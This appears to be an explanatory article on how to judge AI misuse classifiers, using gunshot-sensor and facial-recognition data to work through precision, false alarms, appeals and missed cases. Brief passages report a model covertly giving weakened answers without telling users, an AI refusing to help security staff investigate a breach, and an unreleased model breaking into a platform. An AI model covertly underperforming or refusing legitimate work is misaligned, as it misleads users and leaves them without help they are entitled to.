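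The predicted surge didn't come, but these figures can't show whether the sensors had a modest effect. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) notes that murders have fallen by nearly half over four years both in Chicago and across the country. A before-and-after comparison can't show whether homicides would have fallen by 25% or by 40% if the sensors had stayed on.

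The project's headline finding was that police reached the most urgent 911 calls 4.2 minutes faster after the shutdown. That figure compares spring and summer with autumn and winter, when there are fewer calls, and beats that never had sensors improved about half as much. Comparing the same months of each year, police arrived 2.36 minutes faster in formerly covered beats and 1.10 minutes faster elsewhere, a difference of about 1.3 minutes. The analysis also leaves out calls about gunshots, because police records did not always separate them from sensor alerts, so it can't show whether help now reaches shooting victims later.

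ShotSpotter is also disputed in Detroit. A policy brief from the University of Michigan (2026), which cites a new causal study of the city's system, says that ShotSpotter doesn't speed up police response or deter gun violence, and advises against renewing the contract.

### The same gap in AI safeguards

A monitor that flags misuse after the model has replied is much like a gunshot sensor. The monitor can find more scammers, and sooner, without reducing the amount of money victims lose. Account bans may still be worth having, just as recovered guns may be even if shootings don't fall.

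Kansas City's 911 calls also show the risk of counting the wrong outcome. If a company judged its monitor by how many users report abuse, reports might fall simply because users assume the monitor has already caught it. Losses that banks or police record independently of the monitor would be a safer measure.

A developer could also argue, as the detectors' defenders do, that a monitor that deters nobody may still limit the damage from each attack, for example by warning a business that thieves are using its access key. Counting attacks would not test that claim. The developer would need to state before the study begins that it expects this benefit, then compare the loss per attack with and without the warning.

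## When misuse is rare, how many alerts are right?

In the earlier invented sample of 1,000 conversations, 10% were harmful and about 90% of the flags were right. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, almost all of the same classifier's flags would be false alarms.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose a classifier reads N conversations. The base rate, its recall and its false-positive rate determine how many right and wrong flags it raises:

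right flags = N × base rate × recall

wrong flags = N × (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

Dividing the right flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ [base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate].

This is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The base rate is the probability that a conversation is harmful before the classifier reads it, and precision is that probability after the classifier flags it.

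If a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate screens 10 million conversations, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful conversations. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, which is 99,999. Precision is therefore 90 out of 100,089, or 0.09%, and a reviewer would have to read about 1,100 flagged conversations to find a harmful one. The flags are still informative, since a flagged conversation is about 90 times as likely to be harmful as a random one, but precision is low because harmful conversations are so rare.

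Better recall would hardly improve precision, since a classifier that caught all 100 harmful conversations would still have a precision of only 0.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise precision to 0.9%. The rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million for half the flags to be right, and a developer would need about 110,000 harmless test prompts to expect even one false alarm at that rate.

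The same reasoning gives an upper limit on precision that requires no labelling. A classifier can't correctly flag more conversations than are harmful, so its precision can't exceed the base rate divided by the share of traffic it flags. In shadow mode, Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged 0.05% of live traffic. If 1 in 100,000 conversations in that traffic was harmful, at most 2% of the flags were correct.

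### Filtering in stages

The usual remedy is to check the flags again. Suppose a second classifier checks only the 100,089 flagged conversations and keeps 90% of the right flags and 1% of the wrong ones. That leaves 81 right flags and about 1,000 wrong ones, a precision of about 7.5%. A reviewer now reads about 13 conversations to find a harmful one, but overall recall falls from 90% to 81%.

A third stage with the same error rates would leave 73 right flags and 10 wrong ones if each stage made its mistakes independently. Real stages do worse because they tend to make the same mistakes. The conversations that the first stage wrongly flags are unusual. They might include a medical student asking how a toxin affects the nerves, or a novelist working out a poisoning. Whatever made them look harmful to the first classifier may well make them look harmful to the second, especially if a developer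 trained both on similar examples. If the second stage wrongly kept 20% of these conversations instead of 1%, about 20,000 wrong flags would remain and precision would be 0.4%. A developer therefore has to measure the second stage's false-positive rate on the first stage's mistakes, because the rate on ordinary traffic will probably be too low.

Shared mistakes do less damage to recall. The first stage probably catches the more obvious harmful conversations, so the second stage may keep more than 90% of them. But later stages can't recover the harmful conversations that the first stage misses, even when the last stage is a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* describes a system in which the company's experts review possible abuse only when a classifier has flagged it.

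Another way to filter is to count flags per account, as Anthropic's self-assessment system does. Suppose a harmless user has 20 conversations in a day, each with a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag is 18%, but the chance of three or more is only 0.1%. The errors wouldn't be independent for a virologist who asks about viruses all day, so she could be as likely to get three flags as one.

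### Facial recognition in London

Police in London have published counts that show how much precision can vary in the field. Live facial recognition cameras scan the faces of people walking past, and software compares each face with a watchlist. If the similarity to someone on the list exceeds a threshold, officers receive an alert and decide whether to stop the person.

Early results from police facial recognition were poor. In 2019, an independent review by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray raised doubts about how many alerts were right in trials by the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main police force. A deployment at Oxford Circus produced eight alerts, only one of them for a person the police wanted, according to the 2020 article *London's Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people's faces without their consent last week*.

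The Met's recent figures are far better. Its release *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from deployments between September 2024 and September 2025. The force scanned more than three million faces in that time and had 10 false alerts, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. British Transport Police ran a trial at busy London stations and had scanned over 330,000 faces by June 2026, with no correct alerts and one false one, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

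| | Faces scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, Oxford Circus, 2020 | 8,600 | 1 | 7 | 0.08% | 88% |
| Met, 2024–25 | over 3 million | at least 962 | 10 | 0.0003% | at most 1% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

(The Met's figure for correct alerts assumes that each arrest followed a separate correct alert.)

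At Oxford Circus, a spokesman could truthfully have said that the system wrongly flagged fewer than one face in 1,000, and a critic that seven alerts in eight were wrong. The first figure divides the false alerts by everyone who walked past, and the second divides them by the few people flagged. A third denominator would make the system look better still. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists a six-hour deployment in Ilford, in east London, where the cameras saw about 18,285 faces and the watchlist had 16,843 entries. If the software compared every face with every entry, it made about 308 million comparisons. Even one error in 100 million would have meant about three false alerts that day. (There were none.)

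The two recent rows of the table have the same false-alert rate per face but opposite results. The false-alert rate covers only people who aren't on the watchlist, while precision also depends on how many people on the list walk past and whether the system recognises them. The railway trial's single alert is too little evidence for estimating precision, but the absence of correct alerts is hard to explain by chance. At the Met's rate of about one arrest per 3,100 faces, the trial would have produced about 100 arrests by June. *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (SC Media, 2026) reports a similar rate for the Met's fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, with 173 arrests from over 470,000 people passing. By September the railway police had scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according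 to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026).

The Met lists "crime hotspot" as the reason for its first deployments of 2026, and commuters at a large station may include fewer people the police are looking for. The railway police may also have used a less suitable watchlist, or their cameras may have missed people who were on it. In any case, a company that buys a misuse classifier can't assume it will get the precision another company reports.

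Even a correct match doesn't always lead to action. Big Brother Watch (2025), which campaigns against facial recognition, complained that most of the people flagged in the Met's annual report were not wanted criminals. The first four deployments in the Met's 2026 record produced 33 alerts, and the force classes all of them as true, though one was not confirmed. Fifteen led to an arrest, four to some other outcome and 14 to no action. A classifier's flag can likewise be right about a conversation's content and still give the safety team nothing to do, so a company should report both the share of flags that are right and the share that lead to action.

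An average can also hide differences between groups. Eight of the Met's 10 false alerts were for people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. But if false alerts fell on passers-by at random, the chance of eight or more out of 10 being for black people would reach 5% only if about half of the people scanned were black. Whether chance is a good explanation therefore depends on how many of the people scanned were black, and 10 alerts are too few to be sure either way.

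### OpenAI's classifier for images of child abuse

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, including AI-generated ones. It is free for organisations that OpenAI has vetted. Services have long caught known images by hash matching, which compares an upload with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have identified. A new image has no fingerprint on file, so a classifier has to estimate from its appearance whether it shows abuse.

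OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, a document that describes how a developer built and tested a model and where it performs badly. The card reports offline and online evaluations separately. For the offline work, OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on restricted material from past cases, with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives reports of such images. The online evaluation used images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT.

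ROOST, an organisation that makes free safety software, says in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that the card explains why precision can differ greatly between a prepared test set and real traffic. One reason, which follows from Bayes' rule, is that precision falls as abuse becomes rarer. On a test set in which half the images are abusive, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 98.9%. If one upload in 10,000 were abusive, the same classifier's precision on uploads would be 0.9%. A company can estimate precision on live traffic directly by having trained reviewers check a sample of the flagged images.

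OpenAI estimated that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). It also said that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. The second figure follows from the first, because if the number of correct flags stays the same and the total falls to 52% of what it was, precision rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9.

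Precision that roughly doubles could have gone from 2% to 4% or from 45% to 87%. But the doubling does limit how precise the old tool could have been. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, the new one flags 520 and finds about as many abusive ones. At most about 520 of the original 1,000 were therefore abusive, so at least about 48% of the old tool's flags were wrong. Reducing wrong flags matters a lot because a person has to look at someone's private picture to clear each one.

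Three companies also tested the classifier before its release, but each reported a different measure. At fal, which hosts AI models that generate images and video, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. This is the precision for those flags only. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one flagged case in four led to a ban, but that share depends on the company's rules as well as on whether the flags were right. SafetyKit, a content moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is recall for one kind of material and doesn't measure false alarms.

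The 72% precision would not carry over to a service where abuse is rarer. It means about 2.6 correct flags for each wrong one. If abusive images were a tenth as common and the classifier's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, there would be about 0.26 correct flags for each wrong one, and precision would be 20%. If abusive images were a hundredth as common, precision would be 2.5%.

### What the card leaves unknown

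Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcomed the card and drew attention to its most troubling result. The classifier's main signal flagged 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If the test images are representative, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. Even if the classifier finds "roughly the same number" of abusive images as the old tool, it may still have such a gap, and it may find different children.

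Nobody outside the industry can tell whether competing classifiers are better or worse, because their developers don't publish cards. Rodriguez and colleagues expect similar gaps elsewhere and note that classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's police database, probably perform differently. ROOST adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. Some of this praise comes from people with a stake in the release. ROOST built the classifier into its own software at launch, and Camille François of ROOST is one of Rodriguez's co-authors.

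There is still a strong case for publishing such cards. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes two ways to build these classifiers. Some developers train a model on real abuse material. Others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, which avoids handling illegal images but can miss abuse where the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit. A buyer who isn't told how a classifier was built can't know which kinds of abuse it will miss. Published error rates also help a small company choose a threshold and work out how many reviewers it needs.

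The main obstacle is that the first company to publish exposes its failures while its competitors' stay hidden. ROOST tries to apply some pressure by including a space for a model card beside every outside tool in its software, even if the fields are empty. In its card, OpenAI also calls for shared, independent benchmarks, which would let buyers compare products on the same images.

Even a complete card wouldn't show whether children are safer. ROOST warns that reports of abuse material may rise as more organisations get better tools, even if the amount of abuse doesn't, because the totals measure how much is detected and reported.

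### Reporting precision over a range

A company can measure its classifier's precision on its own traffic once the classifier is running. Before that, it has to assume a base rate, and it rarely knows the true one. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, propose giving precision for several plausible base rates. They study fraudsters who use AI to imitate a person's face or voice on a call. Their hypothetical defence stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate interactions through undisturbed, so its error rates match those of the first-stage classifier above. The table uses their figures for the first three base rates with one stage, and the same formula for the rest:

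| Base rate | Precision with one stage | Precision with two stages and independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 98.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 89.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 44.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 7.5% |

AUC, the ranking measure that many developers publish, would be the same in every row. A developer could accurately quote it, or the 47.6%, on a product page and still badly mislead a customer with rarer misuse. Ho and colleagues also calculate that, at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, letting 99.9% of legitimate interactions through would raise precision from 8.3% to 47.4%.

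The range from 7.5% to 89% reflects real uncertainty. It is arguably too wide to help anyone decide whether to use a classifier, but a short trial in shadow mode can narrow it. If reviewers found that about 45% of the two-stage system's flags were right, the base rate estimated from the table would be around 1 in 10,000. This estimate would depend on accurate error rates. Ho and colleagues warn that a false-positive rate measured on deliberately difficult harmless cases may be too high for ordinary traffic, so it should be measured on that traffic instead. They also recommend reporting results separately for kinds of request with different base rates.

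The precision a classifier needs depends on what happens after a flag. Ho and colleagues point out that more false alarms can be justified when a flag leads to a confirming phone call before a large transfer than when it blocks routine calls. OpenAI also varies its response in ChatGPT. A user who seems to be looking for abuse material gets a warning, loses the conversation and can't use ChatGPT for 24 hours. After repeated violations, OpenAI may close the account or report the user to the authorities. A company can also raise the base rate by checking only the riskiest moments. If a bank examines only calls that request a large transfer, and attacks are ten times as common among them, the one-stage defence moves up a row in the table without any improvement to the classifier.

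## What do false alarms cost, and who pays?

Police officers answer gunshot alerts whether or not anyone has fired a gun, and public auditors have counted how often those trips lead to anything. AI companies publish much less about what happens after a false alarm, so the police figures are a good place to start.

### Gunshot alerts that lead nowhere

Chicago police responded to 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), officers found evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. Leaving out the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome raises the share to 10.9%. Police records link only 2.1% of the alerts to a street stop.

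False alerts also harmed residents. The Inspector General's staff read a sample of stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but didn't match any particular alert. In many, officers had cited the general number of alerts in the area. Frequent alerts had changed how some officers saw and treated people there, so even a false alert could add to the suspicion residents faced.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in 2024, examined 940 gunshot alerts from June 2023. Officers confirmed a shooting in 122 cases (13%), couldn't confirm one in 771 (82%) and classed 47 (5%) as unfounded, for example because the noise came from firecrackers. Auditors estimated that officers spent an average of 32 minutes on each unconfirmed alert and 20 on each unfounded one, or 427 hours in the month if one officer responded each time.

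Nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings, so police might never have learned of them without the sensors. Officers spent about 13 hours on fruitless searches per extra shooting detected. The police department disputes this measure, arguing that officers may find evidence after the first visit and that they reach the scene faster after an alert. The auditors estimated that they arrived 1 minute 38 seconds sooner.

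The vendor's contract ignored false alarms. It required a score of at least 90% on this measure:

score = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed).

In January 2022, ShotSpotter's vendor sent 102 alerts in Manhattan and missed 20 shootings, for a score of 84%. Another 78 false alerts for firecrackers would have raised the score to 90%. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, the Comptroller's office said the contract gave the vendor "a significant incentive to over-report". A company that pays the vendor of a misuse classifier based on recall alone would create the same incentive.

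In *A partially randomized field experiment*, Ratcliffe, Lattanzio and colleagues (2018) tested whether a different make of sensor would reveal more real gunfire in Philadelphia. They matched police camera sites into similar pairs and planned to pick one site in each pair at random for a sensor. Because of installation problems, only eight of the final 17 pairs followed the random draw. Over eight months, the sensors increased recorded gunshot incidents by an estimated 259%. Incidents with evidence of a shooting rose by an estimated 18%, but the interval ran from 39% fewer to 129% more. The sensors clearly gave officers more incidents to attend, but the experiment was too small to show whether they revealed more real shootings.

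### Unconfirmed alerts may still be right

An alert is unconfirmed when officers find no evidence of a shooting, but someone may still have fired. Ratcliffe and colleagues point out that a shot may come from inside a house or from a moving car, and that cartridge cases are hard to find in bad weather or when the exact location is uncertain. The audit can't show how many of New York's 771 unconfirmed alerts were gunfire, so the share of that month's alerts that were right could be anywhere from 13%, if none of the 771 were gunfire, to 95%, if all of them were.

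This uncertainty greatly affects estimates of the sensors' accuracy but hardly affects estimates of the time lost to fruitless searches, which take just as long whether or not someone fired. Reviewers of AI misuse face the same difficulty when a flagged conversation looks suspicious but doesn't reveal what the user intended. If a company records every such case as a false alarm, it will underestimate its classifier's precision. Training the classifier on those records may then teach it to ignore real misuse.

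### Longer waits for other callers

Officers who are searching for cartridge cases can't answer other calls. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026) used Chicago's staged rollout of gunshot sensors to compare changes in districts with and without them. Once the sensors were on, dispatchers took 22% longer to send officers to emergency calls unrelated to gunfire. Officers arrived 13% later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%.

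According to a 2024 draft by Topper and Ferrazares, police took about one minute longer to send an officer to the most urgent 911 calls and two minutes longer to arrive. Only about 3% of these calls led to an arrest, so the drop in arrests amounts to roughly three fewer per 1,000 calls. Chicago police spent around 75 officer-hours a day answering about 70 alerts, which dispatchers gave the same priority as the most urgent 911 calls.

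The pattern of delays supports this explanation. Arrival times rose by 17% on days when a district had fewer officers than usual, and by 8% on days when it had more. The delay was close to zero on the morning shift, which had few alerts, and nearly three minutes on the evening shift. The main weaknesses are that about 45% of calls had no recorded arrival time and that the city was opening police data centres in many of the same districts around the same time. Allowing for the data centres did not change the result much.

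Response times improved more in the areas that lost their sensors in 2024 than elsewhere, but this is weaker evidence. SoundThinking notes that a large difference appeared only in December, three months after the shutdown. If alerts had been tying up officers, the improvement should have started immediately.

Someone who waits two extra minutes for help after an assault can't know that a gunshot alert caused the delay, and no measure of the sensors' accuracy includes the wait. In the Manhattan Institute's review, VerBruggen (2025) suggests that departments hire enough staff to answer their calls before considering whether the extra information is worth its cost.

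### What appeals reveal about wrong bans

For an AI company's users, the most serious result of a wrong flag is usually losing their account. Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of bans and appeals, and its previous figures allow a comparison:

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
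| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold and overturned bans about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. It may also have made one large error and reversed it in bulk. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

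The 10.6% figure covers only bans that users appealed, and it may not hold for all bans in 2026. More than 96% of bans drew no appeal, and people who appeal probably differ from those who don't. A fraudster with 500 accounts is unlikely to contest every ban, while someone who needs Claude for work has a strong reason to. But some innocent users will switch to another company's model instead of appealing. If people who didn't appeal had been banned wrongly as often as people who did, the number of wrong bans would be about 1.2 million. If every wrongly banned user had appealed and won, it would be 42,000. Both figures assume that Anthropic decided each appeal correctly.

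Nor can these totals give a false-positive rate, because they don't include the number of harmless accounts.

Anthropic could estimate what share of bans are wrong by having staff recheck a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed. If 5% of a sample of 1,000 were wrong, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points.

### Claude Fable 5 and the biologists

A wrong flag does less harm to the user if they still get some help. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. If a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said it had made the classifiers cautious so that it could release the model sooner, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

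The false alarms behind that average were spread unevenly across users. The classifiers sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the older model, so a biologist could lose access to Fable 5 for nearly all her work while a tax adviser never saw a notice. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the decision on the grounds that a narrower classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

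In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about what to allow, and fallbacks to a weaker model dropped by about 85% in its tests. Most of the earlier fallbacks were therefore on requests that the company now lets Fable 5 answer. Anthropic had blocked many of these deliberately, as a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless, so they weren't mistakes in the usual sense. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, so drug developers still get the weaker model for that work.

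Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that, at launch, the model also gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. Critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Anthropic apologised within a day or so and agreed to make the restriction visible. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, welcomed the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

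Anthropic warned that users might see more wrong flags after it made the restriction visible. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company explained that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be more robust, while a hidden one can target fewer requests and raise very few false alarms. But users can't report a wrong flag they don't know about. When the restriction is hidden, they may waste days on bad advice, and nobody outside the company can check how rare the mistakes are.

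### Security staff and verified access

Security staff have a similar complaint, because analysing an attack can look much like preparing one. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a post on the blog of Cisco's security research group, describes what happened after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Hugging Face's usual AI model refused to help investigate. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run themselves with fewer restrictions, but the change delayed their response. Bianco argues that attackers avoid this delay by choosing models that don't refuse, and he advises security teams to track how often their own models refuse. One incident can't show how common such refusals are, and he doesn't say how long the delay lasted.

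Developers have responded by offering looser filters to people whose work they have checked. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it gave a small group of security organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity restrictions. It also promised selected biologists a version without the biology restrictions, and has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program for professionals in that field.

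Exempting verified users from a classifier could remove many wrong flags with little loss of recall. Suppose biologists make up 1% of users but receive 80% of a biology classifier's wrong flags. Exempting them would remove those flags, and the classifier would still check the other 99% of users. However, applicants have to prove who they are and wait for approval, which is harder for a student or a small charity than for a drug company.

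### When the review queue overflows

Human reviewers can check only so many flags:

flags reviewed per day = reviewers × hours each × 60 ÷ minutes per flag.

Ten reviewers who each work six hours a day on flags and spend ten minutes on each one can check 360. Suppose the 10 million conversations in the earlier example are one day's traffic, and 100 of them are harmful. The two-stage classifier flags 1,081 conversations, of which 81 are harmful, so the company would need about 30 reviewers. If it has ten and they pick flags at random, they will see only a third of them:

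share of harmful cases reviewed = recall × flags reviewed ÷ flags raised.

That gives 81% × 360 ÷ 1,081, or 27%. The next table compares this classifier with a stricter and a looser setting, using invented figures for both:

| Setting | Flags per day | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmful conversations reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 300 | 60 | 60 |
| Original | 1,081 | 81 | 27 |
| Looser | 3,240 | 90 | 10 |

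The looser setting has the highest recall but the worst result in practice, because the extra false alarms take up review time needed for harmful conversations. A company that reports only the classifier's recall would present the looser setting as an improvement.

If reviewers worked through the flags in order of arrival at the original setting, another 721 would go unread each day. After a month, the backlog would be about 21,600 flags, and a new flag would wait 60 days for a reviewer, during which a fraudster could do a lot of damage. Reviewing the highest-scoring flags first works much better if the scores are reliable, since it has the same effect as a stricter setting. Self-assessment's priority scores serve this purpose. Reviewers could also spend three minutes on each flag instead of ten, but they would make more mistakes.

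People who review AI flags may also tire of false alarms and respond less urgently to the next flag. Ratcliffe and colleagues warn that this may happen to police officers who keep finding nothing when they respond to alerts. If a company reviews flags about biological weapons first, as Chicago did with gunshot alerts, false alarms about weapons will also delay the review of fraud flags.

### Adding up costs and benefits

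A filter is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes:

net benefit = harm averted − (wrong flags × cost of a wrong flag) − (flags reviewed × cost of a review).

Suppose the company hires enough staff to review all 1,081 daily flags at $10 each, and each of the 1,000 wrong flags costs a user $5 in lost time. The total cost is $15,810 a day, or about $195 for each of the 81 right flags, so the filter pays for itself if each right flag averts more than $195 of harm on average. A filter against investment scams could easily avert that much, even if many of the scammers found help elsewhere, but a filter that catches mildly rude messages probably couldn't.

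The filter's break-even point depends heavily on the cost of a wrong flag. If each one costs $500, the filter would have to avert about $6,300 of harm per right flag to break even. A wrong flag might only delay a student asking about cell biology by a few seconds, but it might cost a company with intruders in its network far more than $500. Averages are therefore a poor guide, and a developer should estimate the cost separately for the groups its classifier flags most often.

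A developer knows how many flags its system raises and what its reviewers cost, and it can estimate the share of wrong flags by checking a sample. It usually doesn't know how a wrong flag affects the user, who may abandon the task, redo it by hand or cancel a subscription without saying why, and the harm that flags prevent is even harder to estimate.

The effect of false alarms on users can at least be measured, as Topper and Ferrazares showed by tracking how long police took to respond to calls unrelated to gunshots. A developer could do something similar when it loosens a filter. Anthropic, for example, could check whether biology users finished more of their tasks after the August update than before, and whether other users did too.

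## How can missed misuse be counted?

A company can recheck a sample of its classifier's flags to estimate how many are wrong. Missed misuse is harder to count, because reviewers rarely see conversations that the classifier didn't flag.

Suppose a filter screens 10 million conversations and flags 10,000, and reviewers find that 3,000 of those are harmful. The filter's precision is 30%, but its recall could be almost anything, because nobody has looked at the other 9.99 million. If complaints from victims then reveal 60 missed cases, the company could truthfully report that the filter caught 3,000 of 3,060 known cases, or 98%, even if it had missed thousands. This error, called verification bias, arises when a test's result determines whether anyone checks the case. The term comes from medicine, where doctors who biopsy only patients with suspicious scans don't learn which cancers the scans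 missed.

### ShotSpotter's 97% accuracy

The vendor of ShotSpotter has long advertised 97% accuracy and a 0.5% false-positive rate, and says both figures come directly from what police departments report to it. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which the vendor commissioned, confirmed the calculation. For 2022, the auditors counted 270,367 alerts and found 97.63% accuracy, and customers had reported no gunfire in 0.36% of cases. But the auditors worked from the vendor's own records of customer complaints and did not test the sensors.

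An alert therefore counts as correct unless a police department complains about it. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) point out that Chicago police found no evidence of a gun crime after more than 90% of alerts, and that these alerts affect the advertised figure only if police report them as errors. Many of them may have been right, but New York officers classed 5% of the alerts in the Comptroller's audit as unfounded, about 14 times the share in Edgeworth's figures. The cities and years differ, but a gap that large suggests that police don't report most false alerts to the vendor.

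The figure is even less reliable for missed gunfire. Edgeworth's report opens with an estimate that 88% of gunfire goes unreported to police. If sensors detected 700 of 1,000 gunfire incidents and residents called 911 about 12% of the 300 missed, police would learn of only 36 misses. Even if police reported every one, the sensors' measured detection rate would be 95% (700 of 736) instead of the true 70%.

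Edgeworth tested whether customers who rarely complain had inflated the measured accuracy. Removing the 10% of customers who reported the fewest potential errors lowered it by less than 1%. This is a reasonable check for lazy reporting, but it can't detect errors that no customer knows about.

In *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), the vendor, SoundThinking, rejects a campaign group's charges that the audit is unreliable and that the company never published results from validation tests. A law review article, *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), argues that the company largely skipped such testing. A company spokesperson quoted by the AI Incident Database said that alerts had led Chicago police to hundreds of gunshot victims when nobody had called 911. If so, the sensors find victims whom police would otherwise miss, but that doesn't show how many shootings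 the sensors fail to detect.

Shootings with victims are a better check, because police usually learn about them with or without an alert. An analyst in one Chicago police district compared ShotSpotter's alerts over nine months around 2018 with 135 shootings in which someone was hit. The sensors detected 63 (47%). The district covers a small part of the city, and the comparison would be unfair if any of the shootings were indoors, since the vendor doesn't promise to detect those.

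Later evidence also casts doubt on the 97%. ShotSpotter's Chicago contract set a minimum detection rate of 90% for outdoor gunfire across 12 police districts. South Side Weekly's *Missed Shots* found that the company had not met that threshold for reported shootings at any time since January 2023. Police emailed the company 575 times in 2023 about gunfire they said the sensors had missed, according to The Appeal's *In Chicago, ShotSpotter Failed to Detect Hundreds of Shootings*. The company replied that it consistently exceeded its commitments, "based on the feedback we receive" from the same police department (quoted in Type Investigations, 2024).

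### Checking a random sample of unflagged conversations

The most direct way to count misses is to draw unflagged conversations at random, have experts read them and scale up the result. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of the 9.99 million unflagged conversations in the example and find two harmful ones. The estimated number of misses is 2 ÷ 10,000 × 9.99 million, or about 2,000, and

recall = harmful flagged ÷ (harmful flagged + estimated misses) = 3,000 ÷ 5,000 = 60%.

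An estimate based on two cases is very uncertain. The sample could plausibly contain two harmful conversations if the filter had missed as few as 240 or as many as 7,200, so the 95% interval for recall runs from about 29% to 93%. Even a sample with no harmful conversations would be compatible with about 3,000 misses and a recall of 50%.

A larger sample narrows the interval, but the cost rises quickly. The next table assumes that each reviewer checks 36 conversations a day, as in the earlier staffing example:

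| Conversations sampled | Harmful ones found | Estimated recall | 95% interval | Reviewer-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 60% | 29% to 93% | 278 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 60% | 49% to 71% | 2,778 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 60% | 57% to 63% | 27,778 |

Random sampling relies on reviewers labeling conversations correctly. If they mislabel one in 10,000 harmless conversations as harmful, they will add about one false miss to the smallest sample, or about 1,000 after scaling up. A second expert should check each apparent miss. Reviewers may also overlook harm, which makes recall look too high.

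The sample also has to come from all the relevant traffic. Anthropic's first search for security incidents missed one because it left out the relevant transcripts, and sampling the transcripts it did include could not have revealed that incident. Similarly, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters never covered some contractor exchanges, which The Next Web reports the company had to scan afterwards. A sample of the traffic those filters checked would not have included these exchanges.

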